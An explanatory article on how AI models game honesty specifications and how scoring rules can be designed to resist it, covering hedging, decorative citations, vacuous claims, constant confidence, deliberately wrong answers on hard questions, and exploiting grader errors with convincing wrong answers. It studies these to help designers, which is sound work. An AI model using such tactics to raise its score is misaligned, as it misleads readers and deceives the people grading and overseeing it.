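# How AI models game honesty specifications for their output

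## What an honesty specification asks for and what it means to game one

An honesty specification is a written set of checkable requirements that an AI model's answer must meet to count as honest. A typical one might require the model to name a source for each factual claim, claim only what those sources support, admit doubt where the evidence is thin, and end with its stated confidence, a number for how likely the answer is to be right. These requirements are meant to help the reader learn what is true, how strong the support for it is, and how sure to be.

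The grader is whatever scores an answer against the specification. For some requirements, it can be a short program that counts citations or looks for a percentage on the last line. Checking whether a source supports a sentence is harder. A common tool for this is an entailment checker, a trained model that takes the source text and the sentence and estimates whether one supports the other. It doesn't assess whether the source is correct or whether the sentence is worth including. A language model or a person grades requirements that call for judgement, such as admitting doubt in the right places.

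All of these graders measure features that usually accompany an honest answer, but a model can produce those features without being honest. A model games the specification when its answer scores higher but serves the specification's purpose no better, or less well, whether or not the model intends this.

### How a score turns into pressure

A score affects a model's answers only if some process favours high-scoring ones. Such a process exerts optimization pressure, and for language models it is usually reinforcement learning, preference training or selection among several samples.

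*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to each question (64 in that paper) and a grader scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. A penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model limits these changes.

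The procedure doesn't account for why an answer scored higher than the others in its group. If one answer happens to include an extra citation and the grader rewards it, extra citations become more common.

In preference training, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on these choices without first building a separate model of what raters like. The method, DPO, raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. People are the graders here, and the model learns to produce more of whatever made them choose an answer, whether their reasons were good or bad.

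Best-of-n selection involves no training. The model writes n answers, a grader scores them, and the reader gets the one with the highest score. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the method's weakness to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item. As n grows, the top-scoring answer is more likely to be one the grader overrates. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the scores, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. In the bad case, quality rises and then falls while the grader's score keeps rising. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the name overstates the result, since the theorem also allows quality to improve steadily.

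### One good answer and four gamed ones

Take the question "What causes the seasons on Earth?" and the requirements listed at the start. Suppose the model has an astronomy textbook and an almanac to draw on. A good answer could run:

> The tilt of Earth's axis, about 23.4 degrees, causes the seasons because the hemisphere that leans towards the Sun gets a higher Sun and longer days (textbook). Distance from the Sun is not the cause, since Earth is closest in early January, during the northern winter (almanac). The changing distance probably has a small effect on temperatures too, but I don't know how large. I am 99% confident that tilt is the main cause.

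The reader gets the cause, a reason to drop the most familiar wrong explanation, and a clear sign of which claim is weak. Now suppose the judge simply looks for expressions of doubt. Blanket hedging satisfies it:

> The tilt of Earth's axis may cause the seasons, although explanations vary. The hemisphere that leans towards the Sun possibly gets longer days. Earth might come closest to the Sun in January. Distance could also affect temperatures.

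The judge finds doubt expressed in every sentence and gives the answer full marks. But the reader can no longer tell which question is open, because the claim about tilt now sounds as uncertain as the claim about the effect of distance.

An answer with decorative citations keeps the wording of the good answer but adds four references to its opening sentence: the textbook, the almanac, a general article on the solar system and a paper about the climate of Mars. A program that counts citations would report that this answer is better sourced. The reader either trusts support that isn't there or spends an hour finding out that only the textbook explains anything. An entailment checker would reject the Mars paper, but it would still accept another kind of decorative citation, a reference that agrees with the sentence but played no part in producing it.

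Vacuous claims defeat the entailment checker in another way:

> Earth has seasons (textbook). Temperatures in many places differ between summer and winter (textbook). The date of Earth's closest approach to the Sun falls within the year (almanac).

Each sentence has full support. The answer's factual precision, meaning the share of its claims that the grader judges true or supported, is 100%. It tells the reader nothing that the question didn't already contain. (A sentence copied word for word from the textbook would pass just as easily, relevant or not.)

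The remaining version of the answer is identical to the good one except that it gives 70% instead of 99%. Why a model would lower the number depends on how graders score confidence.

### Scoring a confidence number

Graders usually score stated confidence over many answers and can measure two properties. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results, so about 70% of the answers marked 70% should be right. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

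The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). In the recipe that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses, one sorts the answers by confidence into bins of equal width, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in bin b that are right, and conf(b) is the average confidence in that bin. Zero is the best possible value.

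The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe it as how often a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties count as half, so uninformative confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones give 1.

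Consider a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and writes 70% under every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and the share of right answers are both 70%, so its ECE is zero. Every pair of answers is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A second model also gets 70 right, but writes 95% under the right answers and 60% under the wrong ones. Its ECE looks poor, at 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.215, but its AUROC is 1, and a reader who noticed the pattern could throw out every wrong answer. A grader that rewards only low ECE would still score the first model higher, and the reader who asked about the seasons would see 70% under both a textbook fact and the model's wildest guess.

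Near-constant confidence of this kind occurs in practice. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images, with an estimate taken from the model's internals. On clean images, the two signals were indistinguishable in plots of confidence against accuracy, but the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and the internal estimate had one of 0.92. Some scores respond to both properties, such as the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, but a specification has to choose one of these scores.

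### Two ways for a specification to fail

The general phenomenon has a formal definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe reward hacking as what happens when optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Formally, they compare policies, that is, ways of behaving. Write J₁(π) for what policy π earns on average under the proxy and J₂(π) for what it earns under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, with

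J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards only a clean attic, a robot that cleans the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the owner rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans fewer rooms can't outscore one that cleans more. An honesty specification likewise rewards only some of what its writers care about.

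Skalse and colleagues go on to prove that once all randomized policies are available, a pair escapes hackability only if the two rewards rank policies identically or one of them ranks nothing. So the observation that somebody could game a given specification is worth very little. Nearly every specification has that property, and the interesting matter is whether it happens under realistic pressure, and how. (Gaming as defined above is also slightly wider than their condition, since it includes a purpose that merely stands still.)

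A model can game an honesty specification when the grader misapplies it, crediting a requirement that the answer doesn't meet. Gaming can also happen when the grader applies every requirement correctly but the specification omits something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes in a training experiment. Its rubrics, lists of weighted criteria written for each question, covered the overall quality of medical and science answers, of which honesty was only a part. Some criteria would still fit an honesty specification unchanged, such as one that forbids medically incorrect statements and internal contradictions.

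Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained with GRPO in four runs, one with a weak grader and one with a strong grader in both medicine and science. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both domains. The panel was not used in training.

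The measure of misapplication was the share of criteria for which the model had just started getting credit that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common error, about a third of all cases, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer contained only one part.

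A better grader removes much of the first problem, but a problem remained in the medical run with the strong grader. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same panel who compared the same answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On their seven-point scales, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

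The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Safety disclaimers improved more than any other category, meeting their criteria 25.6% of the time before training and 60.4% after. A disclaimer takes only a sentence and fits almost any medical answer. The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

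The direction of the result looks credible, but its size clearly depends on the questions and the rubric. The rubric-free judges were still told to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate five things, including conciseness, so part of the trained model's defeat is a penalty for length. The reversal was much milder on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. There, the majority vote of the rubric-free judges favored the untrained model on 407 of the 718 prompts without ties. Another limitation is that all the judges were language models.

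### What evidence of gaming has to show

Showing that a model games a specification requires evidence that the score rose, that the specification's purpose was not served, and that the pressure caused the change.

A rise in score is easy to measure, but judging whether the model serves the specification's purpose requires a measure independent of the grader and a baseline for comparison. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. In its traffic example, a driving policy counts as hacking because it does worse on the true reward than typical human drivers. For an honesty specification, the natural baseline is the same model before training, which Mahmoud and colleagues used.

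Most evidence doesn't establish that the grader caused the behavior. A released model that hedges every sentence may have learned to do so from its training texts rather than from a grader. The best way to test for causation is to compare training runs that differ only in the grader. Another way is to introduce the flaw deliberately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that injects known biases into the grader, so that the experimenters know beforehand which weakness a model might exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues have good causal evidence on misapplied criteria because their runs in each domain differ only in the grader, although they ran each configuration only once. Their evidence on omissions is weaker because they trained no model on a repaired rubric, and they acknowledge that the link between presence-heavy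 criteria and worse answers is a correlation.

A model that is unable to report its confidence accurately can produce the same text as one that is gaming the specification. If a model can't tell which of its answers are wrong, it will state the same confidence for all of them, whatever the grader rewards. Looking inside the model helps to distinguish the two cases. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. The probes' estimates were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, so the model had information that its stated confidence didn't reflect. This doesn't establish gaming, because a model may simply be bad at turning such information into a percentage.

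Giving the model the specification is an easier test to run. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the panel scored the untrained model at 0.75 when its instructions included the medical rubric and 0.25 when they didn't. About half of the rubrics' weight lay in criteria that state a fact the answer should contain, so the instructions supplied much of the answer, and the higher score doesn't prove ability.

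Deliberate deception is a stronger charge than gaming because it requires the aim of making the reader believe something false. The definition from Skalse and colleagues compares only the rewards that policies receive, regardless of aims. In best-of-n selection, for example, the model writes the same n answers it would have written anyway, and choosing by score is enough to put the padded one in front of the reader. A model might also deceive in order to score well, which would be both gaming and deception, but showing this would take evidence about the model's goals that neither its scores nor the quality of its answers can provide.

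## Theory: which scoring rules make an honest confidence number the best choice

The writers of a specification that asks for a confidence number must decide how many points each number earns. A model may score best by writing the true probability that its answer is right, or by exaggerating or deliberately answering wrongly, depending on the scoring rule. If the grader always knows which answers are right, the writers can use mathematics to tell these rules apart before anyone trains a model.

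### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

Here p is the probability that an answer is right, and c is the confidence that the model writes under it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that an answer, once written, is either right or wrong. So p represents the uncertainty of a model with limited information.

A scoring rule sets a penalty that depends on c and on whether the answer was right. The rule is proper if writing c = p gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other number does equally well.

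Take the Brier score. A right answer costs (1 − c)² and a wrong one costs c², so the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's choice of c affects only the first term, which is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose the answer about the seasons from the previous section has a 99% chance of being right. Stating 70% confidence in it adds 0.29², or about 0.084, to an expected penalty that would otherwise be about 0.01.

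Without the square, the penalty would be the plain distance between c and the outcome, and the expected penalty would be p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c. This is a straight line in c, so the best number is at one end of the scale. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then do best to write 100%, and one with a 40% chance would do best to write 0%.

The other well-known strictly proper rule is the log score, which gives a penalty of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its expected penalty is also lowest at c = p. Unlike the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1, the log penalty has no upper limit. For a wrong answer, it is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%.

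### Answering wrongly on purpose

Brier published his score in a weather journal in 1950. A weather forecaster can't influence whether it rains, but a language model writes the answer as well as the confidence number, so it has some control over p, the probability that the answer is correct.

That control opens a loophole. If a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), where p is its chance of being right. At 60%, the penalty is 0.24. It drops to zero if the model is certain to be right, which may be beyond its abilities, or certain to be wrong. Any model can make sure it is wrong by writing nonsense, and then honestly report a confidence of 0.

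When a model reports zero confidence in an answer that has no chance of being right, the number is honest and perfectly calibrated, but the reader gets no useful answer. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. They call this behavior confidence reward hacking.

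### How much to pay for a right answer

The obvious repair is to pay the model a point for each right answer and subtract the calibration penalty. The point doesn't depend on c, so the honest number stays the best one for any given answer. What remains to check is whether a better answer always earns more than a worse one. Putting c = p into each rule gives the expected reward at honest confidence:

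- Correctness plus Brier: p − p(1 − p) = p²
- Correctness plus twice Brier: p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)
- Correctness plus log score: p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Rule | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

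A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0 under all four rules, so wherever an entry is negative, the model would score higher by answering that way. Correctness plus Brier never creates this incentive, because p² rises from 0 to 1 as p does.

Doubling the Brier term to put more weight on honesty makes the expected reward negative whenever p is below 1/2. With the log score, the expected reward stays negative until p reaches about 0.648, so a model with a 60% chance of answering correctly would do better to give up on the question.

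A model can also raise its reward by deliberately failing only some questions. Under correctness plus twice Brier, a model that is right on a quarter of some group of hard questions, and honestly reports 25% confidence, earns an average of −0.125 per question. If it replaces half of those answers with nonsense and honestly reports 12.5% for all of them, it earns −0.094. Tan and colleagues show that this strategy works wherever an honest model would earn more at some lower chance of being right than at a higher one. They warn that developers could miss it because it raises the reward only on hard questions, so overall accuracy may keep rising during training while the model abandons them.

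Damani and colleagues built their training method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), on correctness plus Brier. In symbols, the reward for an answer y with stated confidence q is

R = 1[y is right] − (q − 1[y is right])²,

where 1[y is right] equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their theorem has two parts. For any answer y with probability p_y of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p_y. Among all answers that carry their honest number, the expected reward is highest for the answer with the largest p_y. Together, these parts mean that the model does best by giving its most probable answer and the true probability of that answer.

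They add that a similar theorem holds for other proper rules if the penalty is bounded. An example at very low confidence shows why the bound matters. Suppose a model writes 1% and turns out to be right. Its Brier penalty is 0.98, compared with almost nothing if it had been wrong, and the point it earns for correctness just covers the difference. The log penalty for the same answer is 4.6, so being right leaves the model 3.6 points down. A larger reward for correctness only moves the problem to lower confidences, because the log penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0.

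RLCR only just passes this test, because any Brier weight above 1 reopens the loophole for questions with a small enough p. Even at a weight of 1, the expected reward, p², is nearly flat close to zero. Improving from a 5% to a 10% chance of being right adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, while improving from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.05 in both cases. The theorem therefore guarantees only a small reward for effort on hard questions. Halving the Brier term would make that reward larger and keep the honest number optimal.

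### The general conditions

RLCR pays the same bonus for every right answer, whatever confidence accompanies it. Tan and colleagues drop that restriction. They let R₁(c) be any reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and R₀(c) any reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is then

E(c, p) = p R₁(c) + (1 − p) R₀(c).

They call such a scheme strictly non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

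1. As c rises, R₁(c) rises and R₀(c) falls.
2. For every p, E(c, p) is highest at c = p and nowhere else.
3. The reward at honest confidence, E(p, p), rises with p.

The second condition is strict properness, and the third closes the loophole. A weakly non-hackable scheme meets looser versions of the conditions, in which the functions may stay flat and other confidence numbers may tie with the honest one for the best expected score.

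Their main theorem turns these conditions into something one can check with a few lines of calculus. A scheme is weakly non-hackable exactly when there is a function h(c), never positive, such that the slopes of the two rewards are

R₁′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and R₀′(c) = c h(c),

and R₁ is at least as large as R₀ as c approaches 0. If h is negative everywhere, the scheme is strictly non-hackable.

With rewards of this form, the slope of the expected reward E(c, p) with respect to c is (c − p)h(c). When h is negative, raising c increases the expected reward if c is below p and decreases it if c is above p, so the expected reward peaks at the honest number, c = p.

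The comparison at zero confidence shows whether a rule discourages effort. The slope of E(p, p) is R₁(p) − R₀(p), the gap between the scores for a right and a wrong answer at that confidence. This gap can't shrink as confidence rises, so we only need to check it at zero. Correctness plus Brier gives 0 to both right and wrong answers there, which is just acceptable. Correctness plus twice Brier fails because it gives −1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one.

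The weak version of "non-hackable" includes a scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ignores the confidence number. A model trained on this scheme has no reason to answer wrongly, but it can report 100% confidence in every answer without losing points. An honesty specification that asks for a confidence number therefore needs the strict version.

Designers who want to keep the log score can give it a small weight and forbid extreme confidences. Tan and colleagues show that a log term with a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, meets the conditions for confidences above 1/203. Treating any lower confidence as 1/203 closes the loophole.

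Rounding does little harm under a strictly non-hackable scheme. If a specification allows only certain numbers, such as whole percentages, the best choice is one of the two allowed numbers on either side of p.

Strictly non-hackable schemes all give the honest number the best expected score, but they differ in how much they penalize a model for missing it. At p = 0.5, correctness plus Brier lowers the average score by 0.04, compared with writing 50%, whether the model writes 30% or 70%. Another scheme in the same paper gives a score of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It lowers the average score by about 0.03 for writing 30% and 0.06 for writing 70%. A designer who is more worried about overconfidence than excessive caution therefore has a reason to choose the second scheme.

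### Confidence targets

A specification can also instruct the model to decline to answer when it isn't sure enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know." Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

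The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

Their remedy is to write a confidence target t into the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

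p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 50% therefore means a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a target of 75% means 3, and a target of 90% means 9. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.) Giving a share t of a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, and Kalai and colleagues find that version easier to understand.

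Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in exams. The preprint's main addition is to state the penalty in the prompt, because the right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. A made-up load limit for an elevator does more damage than a made-up expansion of an acronym. If the grader hides the threshold, a model that guesses freely scores better at low thresholds and a cautious one scores better at high thresholds, regardless of which is more honest. A model that can see the threshold can adjust when it answers and do well at all of them.

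A model gains nothing from deliberate errors here, since "I don't know" always scores at least as well as an answer that is certain to be wrong. But the reader learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. If t is 75%, an answer with a 76% chance of being right looks the same as one that is almost certain to be right.

A confidence number can replace the whole series of yes-or-no decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, ask the model for c once and then apply every possible threshold. The answer counts as given wherever t is at or below c, and as an abstention wherever t is above c. They rescale the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1, which leaves the break-even point at t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal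 weight on each, gives

- for a right answer: c + (c − c²) = 1 − (1 − c)²
- for a wrong answer: −c + (c − c²) = −c²

The first term in each line comes from the thresholds at which the model answers, and the bracket (c − c²) comes from those at which it abstains. The results equal the rewards of correctness plus Brier.

This gives the square in the Brier score a practical meaning. Writing 90% amounts to accepting every bet with a threshold up to 90%. If the true probability is 60%, the model has accepted the bets between 60% and 90% at an expected loss. If it had written 30% instead, it would have turned down the profitable bets between 30% and 60%.

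Wu and colleagues also try unequal weights. They put most of the weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, cutting off the extremes, and get a form of the log score with limited penalties. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that averaging Kalai's scores with any continuous, non-negative weights w(t) gives a weakly non-hackable scheme, provided that the total weight below each confidence is finite. Conversely, every weakly non-hackable scheme is such an average plus a constant for right answers and a constant for wrong answers, with the first at least as large as the second. If w(t) is positive everywhere, the scheme is strictly non-hackable.

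So choosing a scoring rule means deciding which thresholds matter to readers, which is a more concrete question than how to weigh honesty against accuracy. The equivalence applies only to incentives. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on explicitly stated thresholds, it hardly responded to them, so they turned to confidence numbers.

### What the proofs take for granted

The theorems show which behavior scores best, but not that training will produce it. They also assume that an answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, which fits a quiz question better than a page of medical advice.

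Even for a single claim, rewarding the most probable answer can favor vague answers. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If the grader accepts both as right, the vaguer answer has the larger p and earns more under every strictly non-hackable scheme. "Earth has seasons", with a confidence of 100%, would earn nearly the maximum. A scoring rule can't prevent vacuous claims like this, so the definition of a right answer has to exclude them.

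The most serious assumption is that the grader makes no mistakes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the grading may seep into the confidence estimates. The size of the effect follows from some simple arithmetic, done here rather than taken from the papers. Suppose the grader accepts right answers at rate s and wrong answers at rate f. The chance that it accepts an answer is then

ps + (1 − p)f.

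The reward depends on whether the grader accepts the answer, not on whether the answer is correct. Under a strictly proper rule, the best number to write is therefore the probability that the grader accepts the answer, rather than p, the probability that it is correct. If the grader accepts correct answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f, the probability of acceptance is ps + (1 − p)f. With p = 0.6, s = 0.95 and f = 0.30, this is 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69. A model whose answers are right 60% of the time earns the most on average by writing 69%, and slightly less by honestly writing 60%.

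The distortion is largest for the answers most likely to be wrong, where a warning would be most useful. With the same grader, the best confidence number to report is 43% for an answer that has a 20% chance of being right, and 30% for one that is certainly wrong. When the chance of being right is above 86%, the best number is slightly too low.

A harsh grader can also explain the 70% under the answer about the seasons. Suppose the grader accepts only 70% of right answers, perhaps because it requires a particular wording, and 30% of wrong ones. An answer with a 99% chance of being right then has a 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3 chance of being accepted, or about 70%, so that is the best number to report. Every theorem in this section would still hold if "right" were replaced with "accepted by the grader".

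If s and f were the same for all answers, developers could estimate them by having people check a sample of the grader's verdicts, and then correct the model's numbers. An acceptance rate of 0.69 would convert back to (0.69 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.6. The order of the answers would stay the same, so discrimination wouldn't get worse.

But some wrong answers look more plausible than others, and the model chooses which answer to write. Suppose it has an alternative answer that has only a 50% chance of being right but is so convincing that the grader accepts it 60% of the time when it is wrong. Its chance of acceptance is 0.475 + 0.30 = 0.775. Under correctness plus Brier, its expected score is 0.775², or 0.60, compared with 0.69², or 0.48, for the better answer. The model now scores best by giving the worse answer with the higher confidence, and a correction based on the average f wouldn't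 recover the true 50%.

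## Theory: why a forecaster without knowledge can pass a calibration test

Suppose two models each get 60% of a large set of questions right. The constant model states 60% confidence in every answer. The varied model states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 30% in the rest, and is right exactly 90% and 30% of the time, respectively. The two models have the same ECE but different Brier scores.

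| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Varied model | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

To see where the difference in Brier scores comes from, group the answers by the number written under them. In a group with stated confidence c, where a share a of the answers is right, the average penalty is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The algebra is the same as in the previous section, with a in place of p. Averaging over groups, weighted by size, splits the Brier score into two parts. The calibration term is the average of (c − a)², a version of ECE with squared gaps, and it is zero for both models. The refinement term is the average of a(1 − a), which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the constant model and (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15 for the varied one.

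Refinement also mixes two things, the model's overall accuracy ā and its ability to sort its answers:

refinement = ā(1 − ā) − average of (a − ā)².

The subtracted part is called resolution. The accuracy of each of the varied model's groups differs by 0.3 from the overall accuracy of 0.6, so the model's resolution is 0.09. The constant model has only one group, so its resolution is 0.

The constant model's perfect ECE requires knowing only the model's accuracy. A forecaster who learns the outcome after each forecast can pass a calibration test without even that knowledge.

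### Calibration without knowledge

Someone who knows nothing about the weather can announce a chance of rain every day and still pass an easy test that compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a way to do it: start with 50%, then say 100% whenever the average forecast so far is too low and 0% whenever it is too high. This amounts to repeating yesterday's weather, with 100% after a rainy day and 0% after a dry one. After m days, the average forecast differs from the share of rainy days by exactly 0.5/m, whatever the weather, so after 100 days the gap is half a percentage point.

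A calibration test is harder because it checks each forecast value separately. If only half of all rainy days are followed by another rainy day, it rains on only half of the days with a 100% forecast, and our copycat fails. But in 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass this test too. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected their paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

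The forecaster has to randomize. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) recounts Oakes' proof that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence. An opponent who can compute today's forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, making every forecast off by at least 50 points. If the forecaster draws the number at random, the opponent may know the method and all past forecasts but can't know today's number. Kakade and Foster found that randomly rounding an otherwise deterministic forecast adds enough randomness.

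Hart's proof treats the problem as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. Calibration would be easy if the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself be random. Each day, the forecaster would work out the chance of rain and round it to the nearest of ten allowed values (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%). Rounding would add at most 5 points of error. Over 1,000 days, chance fluctuations would add at most another 5 on average, so the expected calibration error would be no more than 10 points.

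So for every rainmaker, some forecaster can keep the error small. The proof needs one forecaster who can do this against every rainmaker, and that doesn't normally follow. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it does follow in a two-player game if each player has finitely many strategies and may randomize among them. With ten allowed forecasts and 1,000 days, the game is finite, so some random strategy keeps the expected error within 10 points against all possible weather, without using any knowledge of the weather. In general, N³ days are enough for an error of 1/N, so getting within one point takes at most a million days.

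The minimax argument shows only that such a strategy exists, but other proofs construct one. Hart adds that the same approach gives forecasts that beat any other forecaster's Brier score by that forecaster's calibration error. A forecaster can thus remove the calibration term with feedback alone, but needs information about the weather to improve on the refinement term.

### Tests other than calibration

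One might hope for a cleverer test. Several papers, including one by Sandroni in 2003, had already shown that ignorant experts can pass particular tests, and Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to a whole class. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The test rarely rejects an expert who knows the true probabilities, whatever process generates the data. Call the highest chance of a wrongful rejection ε.
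- The verdict at any time depends only on the forecasts and outcomes so far.
- The expert knows the test and may randomize.

Under these conditions, if a test wrongly fails true experts with probability at most ε, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with probability as close as one likes to 1 − ε, no matter what the data turn out to be. For example, if the test fails true experts at most 5% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can pass almost 95% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't prevent this.

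One way to relax the assumptions is to let the tester know that the data follow some simple pattern, such as independent days with a fixed chance of rain. She could then reject theories that don't fit, but she could also estimate that chance from the data and wouldn't need the expert. A more useful change is to require the expert's entire theory in advance, including forecasts such as "if it rains tomorrow, there is an 80% chance of rain the day after". In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that rarely rejects the truth and that an ignorant expert can't be sure of passing. Their earlier theorem implies that any such test must use predictions about days for which there are no data yet.

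The theorem covers only whether a forecaster passes or fails the test. Informed forecasters can still get better Brier scores than ignorant ones, and a grader can still rank a score of 0.15 ahead of 0.24. But the Brier score alone can't distinguish ignorance from a hard question. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still gets 0.25 on every toss.

### Measures that reward false numbers

Calibration measures avoid that problem because they approach zero for a forecaster who knows the coin's bias. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call this property completeness. They also want soundness, meaning that a measure penalizes systematically wrong forecasts heavily, and truthfulness. A measure is truthful if forecasters who know the true probabilities minimize their expected penalty by stating them. Proper scoring rules are truthful but not complete,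 and ECE is complete under their definition but far from truthful.

One example repeats a block of three events: a fair coin landing heads, something that certainly won't happen and something that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Because the coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time, the honest forecaster has a small calibration error, about 0.008 on average after 300 blocks. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coin. If it lands heads, they say 50% for the impossible event as well, and if it lands tails, they say 50% for the certain one. Exactly half of the events marked 50% then happen, so the strategic forecaster gets a calibration error of zero by pretending not to know something.

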